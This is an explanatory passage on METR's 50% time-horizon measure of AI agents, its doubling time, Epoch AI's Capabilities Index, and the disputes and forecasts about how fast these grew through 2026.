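β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from 10 minutes to 20 counts as the same step as going from 10 hours to 20. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician Fithian (2026) disputes this for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes, which are almost equally difficult for models.

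Imagine a model that attempts many tasks of four different lengths:

| Time a person needs | Attempts that succeed |
|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 86% |
| 32 minutes | 65% |
| 2 hours 8 minutes | 35% |
| 8 hours 32 minutes | 14% |

A curve with β = 0.6 and h = 64 minutes passes through all four points. The model's 50% time horizon is therefore 64 minutes, even though none of the tasks was that long. The same curve reaches 80% at 13 minutes and 99% at 19 seconds. METR also publishes 80% horizons, but not 99% ones, partly because it would need many very short tasks, which are hard to time people on reliably.

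In the last stage, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time.

The table shows some of the estimates that METR published in January 2026, before it corrected a mistake in the fitting that March.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
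| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |

The horizon grew by a factor of 91 in the 32 months between the first model and the last. That is 6.5 doublings, or one every 4.9 months. METR's trend line, which also includes the other leading models of the period, gives a doubling time of 4.3 months.

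### What a time horizon does not mean

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, not to how long the model works. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they often write code in one go and look fewer things up. But an agent can also run all night on a problem an expert would solve in ten minutes.

A large amount of work also doesn't make a task long. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand agents could divide them up. The tasks in its set are supposed to be hard to split this way. A typical long one is debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier repairs can understand. For the same reason, the 10,000 agents that spent up to 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes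 problem do not have a time horizon of 880,000 hours.

The 50% is also easy to misread as a model's chance of success on each task. GPT-5 had an estimated horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Giving such a model the same task again after it fails may therefore not help.

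The horizon is also a poor guide to what share of a job a model can do. METR compares models with people new to the project, such as a freelancer on the first day. An experienced employee might finish the same "two-hour" task much sooner. METR's tasks have clear instructions and a result that software can score, whereas most jobs involve other people and vaguer standards. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and worse still when people judge their work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

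Recent models still have this weakness. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, although two of them have the highest ECI scores of any model.

### From seven months to under four

In March 2025, METR originally estimated that the time horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It revised this estimate in January 2026 in *Time Horizon 1.1*, using 228 tasks instead of 170. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR remeasured 14 models and kept its old estimates for the earliest ones.

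| Published | Models since | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| January 2026 | 2019 | 196 days (6.5 months) | 3.6 times |
| January 2026 | 2023 | 131 days (4.3 months) | 6.9 times |
| January 2026 | 2024 | 89 days (2.9 months) | 17 times |

The confidence interval for the 131-day doubling time runs from 107 to 161 days. METR gave no interval for the 89-day estimate, which is based on models from a period of less than two years.

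In November 2026, METR published new results with a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. Commentators usually quote the three headline doubling times in order, as 7, 4.3 and 3.6 months. Much of the drop from 7 to 4.3 months comes from starting the trend line in 2023 instead of 2019. This shows that horizons grew faster after 2023 than before, but not that growth has kept speeding up, because METR's January figure for models since 2024 was already shorter than 3.6 months.

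Errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans affect the doubling time less than they affect the time horizons themselves. If every task takes humans twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles, but the doubling time stays the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a re-analysis, varied how the calculation treats these human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in each case.

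AI time horizons grew faster in 2026 than the earlier trend implied. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes predictions from mid-January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra guessed 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, reached around 12 hours. By November, GPT-6 Astra had reached about a work week, near the top of Cotra's range with a month of the year left.

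The estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model solved nearly all the tasks, so the task length at which it would succeed half the time depended on the few long tasks it failed, and the human completion times for many of those were guesses. In May, METR put a warning on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, so it needed longer tasks to follow the trend further.

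### METR's November 2026 update

On 20 November, METR published results from a harder set of tasks. The new set includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, as well as more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of public models on skills that matter for automating AI research. Its full title includes a warning that these skills "are getting harder to measure".

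Growth remained exponential on the tasks with checkable answers. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this task length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If a work week is 40 hours, the new task length is 7.5 times the January estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, or 2.9 doublings.

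Figures for such long horizons are necessarily rough. Three attempts at a 40-hour task take an expert three weeks of full-time work, and some attempts will fail. Most of the human times in the new set are therefore estimates. Even in January, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks.

By contrast, models did poorly on the open-ended tasks, which call for judgement and can't be scored by software. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations that METR could use in its own research. METR's researchers graded the designs and found none of them useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of the coverage in *MIT Technology Review*. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

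The models did improve at designing evaluations. A year earlier, METR had rated their work "clearly below the bar", while Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar". Evidently, an evaluation can come close to an acceptable standard and still not be one a researcher would choose to run.

These grades can be ranked, but nobody can say whether the step from "clearly below" to "borderline above" is larger or smaller than the next one, so they can't yield a doubling time. There are also few such tasks. METR's Matt Putz told *MIT Technology Review* that tasks of this kind are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify", and he expects trends for them to remain difficult to establish.

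The gap fits what is known about training with verifiers. Only a few people can judge whether an evaluation would help METR, and each judgment takes them time, so there is much less feedback for reinforcement learning than in programming. Two days before METR's update, OpenAI reported a similar gap. Its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easy to check.

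The main dispute is over how far skill at checkable tasks carries over to judgement. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and long-time sceptic of benchmark results, welcomed the new tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

### Doubling times for other tasks

In July 2025 METR also compared time horizons across subjects, using existing benchmarks in areas such as contest mathematics, science questions, self-driving and operating a computer through its screen. It mostly estimated how long the tasks take people rather than timing them. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, but the horizons themselves differed widely. Those for operating a computer were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and mathematics. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

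If time horizons in two domains double at the same rate, the domain with shorter horizons trails the other by a fixed delay. A domain whose horizons are 64 times shorter than software's is six doublings behind, so at 4.3 months per doubling it would reach today's software horizon in about 26 months. But the rates can differ. In METR's comparison, self-driving horizons doubled about every 20 months, and at that pace six doublings take about ten years.

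The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures the length of hacking and cyber-defence tasks by how long they would take a human expert. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 put the doubling time at roughly eight months for tasks that models complete without help. At that rate, task length grows 2.8 times a year, well below the 6.9 times that METR reported a month later for models since 2023. The two organisations used different tasks, and the Institute's estimate predates every model released in 2026.

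The Institute also sorted tasks by the skill they require. Models completed about half of its apprentice-level tasks in 2025, up from about a tenth in early 2024. A score of one half can double only once more, so task length is a more useful measure of the trend.

*TasteVal*, by Jaffe and Sherburn (October 2026), measures something closer to research judgement. A model receives one of eight open-ended AI research problems, decides which experiments to run and draws conclusions from the results. The same coding agent always carries out the experiments, so a better result must come from better choices. The score, *experimental efficiency*, compares how much computing power different researchers' experiments need to make the same progress.

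Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard. The leading models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that growth was steady, a model would have matched the best human attempts about three and a half months before Opus 5.5.

Opus 5.5 thus beat experts at choosing experiments but designed no evaluation that METR wanted to use. These results are compatible because an experiment in *TasteVal* produces a result that can be scored, so a model can find out within the task whether its last idea worked. The usefulness of an evaluation depends on what METR's staff need to know, which the model can't learn from experiments within the task. The series also covers only three or four doublings on eight problems, which is enough to show rapid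 improvement but not to establish a stable rate.

A doubling time makes sense for experimental efficiency because efficiency, like time, has a true zero. A researcher who needs half the computing power for the same result is twice as efficient.

### One score for many benchmarks

Single benchmarks track progress poorly over many years, because early models score near 0% and later ones near 100%. Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to combine benchmarks, and it now includes 41 of them, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the method.

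The method comes from school testing, where it lets examiners compare pupils who sat different exams. Suppose model A took an easy test and a medium one, and model B took the medium test and a hard one. Their scores on the medium test show which model is better, and this shows how much harder the hard test is than the easy one. With enough overlaps like this, the method can place a 2023 model and a 2026 model on the same scale even if they never took the same test.

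Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D))).

C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. METR uses the same S-shaped curve, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. A computer program fits C, D and α to all the scores together. It uses no data on release dates or computing power, so nothing forces the index to rise over time.

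The slope makes a large difference. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of D = 145.4.

| | WeirdML (α = 0.08) | ARC-AGI (α = 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

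In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best ECI score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the leading models would go from 20% to 80% on a benchmark like ARC-AGI in about 11 months, but would need two and a half years on one like WeirdML. AI progress would therefore look much faster to someone who followed only ARC-AGI than to someone who followed only WeirdML.

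Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, beating GPT-6 Astra's 169. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it about a week later. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so the record rose 24 points in 15 months, or about 19 points a year. That is faster than the earlier trend, though comparing two models gives weaker evidence than fitting a trend to many.

### Why the index has no doubling time

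Epoch AI set its scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. It could just as well have chosen 30 and 50, which would lower every model's score by 100 points without changing any prediction about benchmarks. A score of 174 therefore doesn't mean 16% more capability than a score of 150.

| | Epoch AI's scale | The same scale, 100 points lower |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 150 | 50 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 74 |
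| Increase | 16% | 48% |
| Time for GPT-5's score to double at 14 points a year | 10.7 years | 3.6 years |

Temperature in degrees Celsius works the same way. A 20 °C day is not twice as hot as a 10 °C day, and in Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 68 and 50.

Whether an index is speeding up does not depend on its scale. If it rises by 14 points one year and 28 the next, it has risen twice as fast in the second year, even if every score is reduced by 100 or multiplied by ten. Epoch AI therefore advises readers to ignore the slope itself and look for changes in it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found such a change at Anthropic, whose models' scores on the index have risen about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before.

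Finding a speed-up also assumes that the points on the scale are evenly spaced. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* explains that a rise from 100 to 110 should, in theory, be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that benchmarks can rank models but can't support this assumption, because a small rise in score may be a large gain in usefulness, or the reverse. With scientific breakthroughs, for example, going from never succeeding to succeeding occasionally matters more than any later improvement in the success rate.

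Under the formula, each extra point multiplies a model's odds on a benchmark (its score divided by the share it gets wrong) by the same factor, e^α. Odds have a true zero, so it is meaningful to say that they double. At 14 points a year, they double every 2.8 months on ARC-AGI (3.3 points) and every 7.4 months on WeirdML (8.7 points). The doubling time therefore differs by benchmark, and none of these figures is the doubling time of capability itself.

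Another conversion uses time horizons. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points went with roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. A rise of 14 points a year would then be 2.8 doublings, or one every

12 / 2.8 = 4.3 months,

which matches METR's 131 days. The conversion has held up reasonably well since. GPT-6 Astra scored 19 points more than GPT-5, or 3.8 doublings' worth. Starting from GPT-5's horizon of 3.6 hours, this predicts about 50 hours, not far from the work week that METR reported.

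The two measures overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measures would be. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists METR's time horizon tasks among the components of the ECI. Many of the other components, like METR's tasks, have answers that a computer can check, so both measures could rise even if AI systems' judgement improved more slowly. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that time horizons converted from ECI scores are dozens of times longer than those OpenAI and Google observe in their own work.

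## How far can the doubling times be trusted and extended?

METR's doubling times are based on a couple of hundred tasks and a few dozen models. METR and its critics have rerun the calculation many times with different tasks, estimates of how long the tasks take humans, and curves. Most of these changes shift a particular model's time horizon a lot but the doubling time much less. Forecasts are less reliable, because curves that fit past data equally well can give dates years apart for reaching the same time horizon.

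### Which tasks, and since when?

For its January 2026 revision, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. The estimated time horizon fell 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rose 55% for GPT-5, although the models had not changed. Lower estimates for old models and higher ones for new models make the trend steeper. For models since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, which means the time horizon grows 6.9-fold a year instead of 4.6-fold. METR thinks the new tasks probably cover a slightly different range of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them.

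The start date matters even more. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes on the revised tasks. METR's three doubling times from January give very different predictions for the best model a year later:

| Trend line starts in | Doubling time | Predicted horizon after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 92 hours |

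By November 2026, GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks of about a work week. If that means 40 hours, the middle prediction was nearly right and the other two were off by a factor of about two.

The match is partly luck. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, and doubling every 131 days from those two values gives between 20 and 84 hours after a year. A correction that METR (2026) explained in March also lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. A horizon that starts 20% lower has to double every 3.7 months, instead of every 4.1, to reach 40 hours in a year. The November result also comes from a different set of tasks.

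Companies can train their models on the kinds of task that METR uses. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks were of the lengths that mattered most for the leading models at the time, so solving one or two more could raise a model's horizon noticeably. Most of the 14 were cybersecurity puzzles or machine learning jobs, and OpenAI has said openly that it trains its Codex models for both. A commenter replied that many different success curves still produce an exponential trend. That settles a doubt about how the trend is calculated, but it doesn't show that models improved as fast at work nobody trained them for. The exponential growth that METR found in other subjects is a better reply, although the data in its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) were less robust than those for software.

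A few tasks can still change the result for one model. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, so a developer could train on them by accident or on purpose. When METR left these out, most horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference came from a few tasks that involve optimising machine learning code, including one that Opus 4.6 always completed and Opus 4.5 never had. METR suspects that the drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can matter, because Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks and Opus 4.6 is good at optimisation in general.

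### How long do the tasks take people?

METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks, so the times for the other 26 are estimates. METR checked such estimates on tasks that people had also completed, and calculated that 80% fall within a factor of four of the true time. A single timed attempt is only slightly more accurate, with 80% of attempts falling within a factor of three.

Errors of this size inflate the longest task estimates. If twenty tasks all take eight hours but their estimates range from two hours to 32, every task labelled "32 hours" is overestimated, and a model that solves one appears to have done four times as much work as it did. METR tried to correct for this effect and estimated that the leading models' horizons were about 30% too high, though the true figure could be anywhere from zero to 60%. In a cruder check, METR counted every task longer than eight hours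 as exactly eight, which lowered recent models' horizons by 10% to 15%.

In a November 2026 reanalysis, ErnestScribbler found that if the human times were off by as much as two people typically differ, all the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. When the reanalysis also accounted for failed human attempts, horizons rose by 28% to 47%, because people who gave up on a task would have needed longer than those who finished it. The doubling time changed by no more than 10% throughout, which is less than two weeks on 131 days.

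That stability depends on the errors being similar for short and long tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to stronger people. If METR had, and these people finished the longest tasks in half the time a typical professional would need, the best recent models' horizons would be double METR's estimates, while GPT-4's would stay the same. Horizons would then have doubled 7.5 times between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 instead of 6.5, and the doubling time would be 4.3 months instead of 4.9.

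A statistician who works with METR, commenting on another reanalysis, was surprised that critics didn't focus more on the estimated times. Relying on estimates will become a bigger problem as models move on to tasks that take weeks, because few people can be paid to repeat them.

### When models outgrow the tasks

Cotra reports that METR's set has 19 software tasks that take people more than eight hours, and that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The confidence interval for the model's time horizon extended to 66 hours, although METR had no data on tasks longer than 30 hours.

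With so little evidence from long tasks, results on short ones can affect the estimated horizon in strange ways. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that take people less than 15 minutes. When METR counted all of these failures as successes and refit the curve, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the change only improved its record.

The slope of the curve explains this. Suppose a model succeeds at 70% of four-hour tasks. Its success rate falls to 50% at 10.6 hours if it declines gently as tasks get longer (β = 0.6), but at 7.7 hours if it declines more steeply (β = 0.9). Failures on easy tasks flatten the curve, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks.

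METR tried eleven other ways of relating success to task length. Reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. The method that best predicted results on tasks not used to fit it was simpler than METR's, with one slope for all models. Most of the alternatives stayed within METR's published intervals, which METR thinks reflect its uncertainty fairly but are very wide.

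Longer tasks solve part of the problem, and METR introduced some in November. But tasks may not keep getting harder in the same way as they get longer. If horizons grew from 40 hours at METR's November rate for three more years, they would reach about 41,000 hours, or 20 years of one person's work. Cotra doubts that many software tasks take even a few months in the sense that finding one bug takes an hour, because a team can split a six-month project into parts that people work on separately.

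If long projects are mostly made up of shorter tasks, an agent that reliably finishes 80-hour tasks might be able to work through a project of any size. Manager agents could divide up the work and keep records for the others. The horizon would then rise sharply without a matching increase in ability. Cotra expects this to work for a surprising number of projects but not all, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task. One of Cotra's colleagues at METR has proposed measuring long tasks by how long a large team would need to complete them.

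### Which curve goes through the points?

METR fits a straight trend line on a logarithmic scale, so going from 3 minutes to 30 counts as the same amount of progress as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If Fithian is right about the nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, the first step is much easier than the second.

The leading models crossed most of that easy stretch between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so it may explain some of the fast growth since 2023. It can't explain the growth after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was entirely above the easy range. Horizons rose from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 nine months later, doubling about every 3.7 months.

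Researchers also disagree about whether growth switched to a faster steady rate or is still speeding up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of trend, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date. It fitted each trend to the early AI models, predicted the next six months, then added another model to the data and repeated the process, so that a curve could not score well merely by fitting old data.

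Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, and one for earlier models, best described progress on METR's horizons, the ECI and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. A single straight line was best on a fourth measure, based on WeirdML, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. This may be because developers have not trained as heavily for those conditions, but it could also be because there was only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

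The broken line suggests that one change in training, around 2024, raised the growth rate to a new level. But several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise rate. The choice of curve matters more the further the trend is extrapolated.

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four curve shapes to METR's results up to GPT-5.2. All four fitted about equally well, but their forecasts quickly diverge. The table gives the average date at which each curve reaches two task lengths with 50% success. The second length, 125 years, is a threshold associated with the AI Futures Project's forecasts of fully automated programming.

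| Shape of the trend | One-month tasks | 125-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential (steady doubling) | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Quadratic (doubling ever faster) | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Power law (also speeding up) | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

Thomas Kwa of METR replied that results going back to 2019 would rule out some of these shapes, and expected a steady exponential or a slightly accelerating curve to fit best. When the post's author added the older models, all four shapes still fitted about equally well, and none reproduced the visible kink where growth speeds up.

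### Why a slowdown is hard to see coming

An S-curve is nearly exponential until it gets close to its ceiling. If a horizon starts at H₀, has a ceiling K and at first doubles every T months, one common S-curve is

H(t) = K / (1 + (K/H₀ − 1) × 2^(−t/T)).

While H is far below K, the 1 in the denominator has little effect, and the formula reduces to H₀ × 2^(t/T), which describes steady doubling. The table compares the two formulas for a horizon that starts at 5 hours, initially doubles every four months and cannot exceed 1,000 hours.

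| Time from start | Steady doubling | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 40 hours | 39 hours |
| 2 years | 320 hours | 243 hours |
| 3 years | 2,560 hours | 720 hours |
| 4 years | 20,480 hours | 954 hours |

After a year the curves differ by 3%. METR's confidence intervals often extend a factor of two in each direction, so nobody could tell the curves apart then or a year later. By the time the gap became obvious, the horizon would already be most of the way to its ceiling.

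The forum post put its ceiling on ability, which rises with the logarithm of task length, rather than on task length itself. The middle of an S-curve in ability is almost straight, so task length also seems to double steadily for a while. Whether the ceiling is on ability or task length, a good exponential fit is not evidence against a ceiling further up. A good S-curve fit is not evidence that a ceiling exists either, since curves without one fit the same data.

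### Why are horizons so much shorter inside AI companies?

In November 2026, Naam argued that METR's chart is badly misleading, using figures that companies now publish on how often agents finish their researchers' real work. Naam compared 80% horizons, the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Converting ECI scores into task lengths gives the best models of September 2026 an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times Naam's central estimate for work inside OpenAI and 177 times the one for Google, which implies horizons of about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. When Naam compared each company's horizon with the benchmark figure for a matching model, the gaps shrank to 33 and 41 times.

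OpenAI's own figures appear in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published that November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the share of delegated research tasks that agents completed without human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

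METR's S-shaped curve can turn these shares into rough horizons. If the two groups of tasks take people 2.8 and 5.7 hours on average, the October figures imply a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes, which is close to Naam's 12 minutes. For March, the same calculation gives 51 and 13 minutes.

The evidence from real work therefore supports Naam on how long the horizons are, but only partly on how fast they grow. The 80% horizon hardly changed, while the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend. A curve through two points is weak evidence, especially for the 80% horizons, which are far shorter than the shortest tasks in the table.

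OpenAI also warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. If they learned to delegate the tasks that suit agents, the success rate would rise even without any improvement in the models. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) makes the same point about these figures. The rise would understate the models' improvement if researchers had instead begun delegating more ambitious tasks.

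Naam's article lists three objections from critics: that the ECI may be the wrong measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and that some real tasks are impossible. Impossible tasks can have a large effect on the estimates. A researcher might ask an agent to make a method work that can't work, or to fix a fault in a system it has no access to. If a fifth of all tasks are like that, a perfect agent succeeds 80% of the time at every task length, and an agent with any weakness has no 80% horizon. If a fifth of the tasks behind OpenAI's October figures were impossible, removing them would raise the estimated 80% horizon from 16 minutes to about 44, and the 50% horizon from 2.2 hours to 4.1. These corrections are large, but much smaller than a factor of 33.

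METR and OpenAI also measure hours differently. METR times professionals who are new to a project, whereas OpenAI estimates how long its work would take a person, presumably someone who knows the company's code. If that person is three times as fast as a newcomer, 4.1 hours at OpenAI corresponds to about 12 on METR's scale. With both corrections, the gap to a 40-hour horizon would shrink from 18-fold to about threefold. The numbers behind both corrections are invented, but they show that a mismatch in definitions could account for much of the difference at 50% success.

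The 80% horizons are less reliable still, even on METR's own tasks. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* distinguishes between an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty for its length and an 80% chance on a task picked at random. The random task has a lower chance of success because unusually hard tasks lower the average more than unusually easy ones raise it. For what was probably Opus 4.5, the two definitions gave horizons of about 110 and 5 minutes respectively, while METR's published value was 42 minutes. The statistician who works with METR had used the random-task definition in a similar model and got horizons twice as long as METR's. Part of the disagreement comes from the estimated human times, which make tasks of the same length look more varied in difficulty than they are.

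METR (2026) gives another reason for caution. Its curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit easy and hard tasks separately. A model that improves on very hard tasks can get a flatter curve and so a lower 80% horizon.

A critic on the other side argues that METR's chart understates progress. People fail long tasks more often than short ones, so asking a model to succeed half the time at every length sets a standard that people may not meet. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* instead compares models with the human success rate at each length. If a model's success rate falls no faster than people's as tasks get longer, its horizon by this measure can become absurdly long, as in the title. The critic admits that the result is very sensitive to METR's human data, which come from people who did not always try to finish the tasks. A stronger human standard moved the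 estimated date of human-level performance from early to late 2026.

Task length also predicts success less well in real work than on METR's tasks. Between August and mid-October, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of requests to watch training runs for problems but only 25% of requests to write code for running models, according to EconoTimes. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report with the same main title, announced an automated "research intern" that could do some tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. That is compatible with frequent failures on four-hour tasks, because OpenAI was describing well-defined work under human direction. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though models had automated some parts of it.

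### What if the inputs grow more slowly?

Horizons have grown while developers rapidly increased both computing power and reinforcement learning, and neither can keep growing forever. Reinforcement learning had the most room to grow because it began as a tiny part of training. If it goes from 1% of a company's training compute one year to 50% the next, while the total grows fourfold, the compute for reinforcement learning grows 200-fold. After that, its share can at most double, so its compute soon can't grow much faster than the total.

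*thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, from around the time of GPT-5, argues that this one-off catching up could explain the recent acceleration. If it ended soon, it would have brought the older trend forward by less than a year without changing its long-run slope. No slowdown is visible so far. GPT-5 had a horizon of 3.6 hours in August 2025, and growth to 40 hours by November 2026 means a doubling time of 4.3 months. That doesn't refute the argument, because faster progress in pretraining may have replaced the catching up as the cause of fast growth in 2026, as OpenAI's loss curve suggests.

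The forecast depends heavily on whether and when growth returns to a seven-month doubling time. In the table, the starting point is 40 hours and a year of work is 2,000 hours.

| Doubling time from now on | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months throughout | 400 hours | 4,100 hours (two years of work) |
| 3.6 months for a year, then 7 | 400 hours | 1,300 hours (eight months) |
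| 7 months throughout | 130 hours | 430 hours (under three months) |

Slower growth in computing power would have a more gradual effect. If training compute slowed from doubling every six months to doubling once a year, while training efficiency kept doubling every eight months,

1/12 + 1/8 = 1/4.8,

so effective compute would double every 4.8 months instead of every 3.4. Were task length to follow effective compute in proportion, its doubling time would go from 3.6 months to about 5, and its yearly growth from tenfold to roughly fivefold. The slowdown would be larger if many gains in efficiency appear only in bigger training runs, or if researchers need more computing power to discover them. It would be smaller if AI systems made researchers much more productive with the computing power they have.

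### How past forecasts have done

Several forecasts are old enough to score, some only roughly. The first two rows of the table start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon and project it forward using doubling times that METR gave in March 2025. METR's headline estimate was seven months, but it noted that growth might have sped up in 2024 to a doubling every four months.

| Forecast | Prediction | Measured |
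|---|---|---|
| METR's seven-month trend, March 2025 | 8 hours by November 2026 | about 40 hours |
| METR's possible four-month trend, March 2025 | 38 hours by November 2026 | about 40 hours |
| "Very fast" case discussed by Greenblatt | 8 hours by August 2025 | 2.3 hours |
| AI 2027, accelerating curve | 4 hours at 80% success by the end of 2025 | about 42 minutes |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 24 hours by the end of 2026 | about 40 hours by November |
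| Cotra, March 2026 | over 100 hours by the end of 2026 | about 40 hours by November |

The most successful prediction extended the recent trend and ignored the slower years before 2024. In March 2025, that would have meant relying on very few models, which is why METR didn't make it the main forecast. None of these forecasts covered more than two years, so their record provides little evidence about the 2030 dates in some extrapolations.

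Cotra's first guess was too low, and the second has so far been too high. In January, Cotra gave a one-in-five chance that the time horizon would be less than about 15 hours by the end of the year, and Opus 4.6 had nearly reached that in February. Cotra then correctly considered it implausible that agents would still struggle with 24-hour tasks after ten more months, and raised the guess to over 100 hours on tasks like METR's. The later guess could still come true with models that METR has not measured, and the task sets differ.

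Ryan Greenblatt had seen reasons to expect very fast progress in 2025, because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning on programming tasks with checkable answers. By August, progress was faster than before but had not jumped as this argument implied. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, calculated a doubling time of about 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 days for 2024 and 210 over the longer run.

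*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes AI systems speeding up AI research until they surpass people at nearly everything. It assumed that each doubling of the horizon would take less time than the last. Commenters on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) compared it with results that August. GPT-5 completed 25-minute tasks with 80% success, and one commenter thought an eightfold rise in that length by December was very unlikely. The best score on SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, was about 75%, while the scenario predicted 85% by the end of the month.

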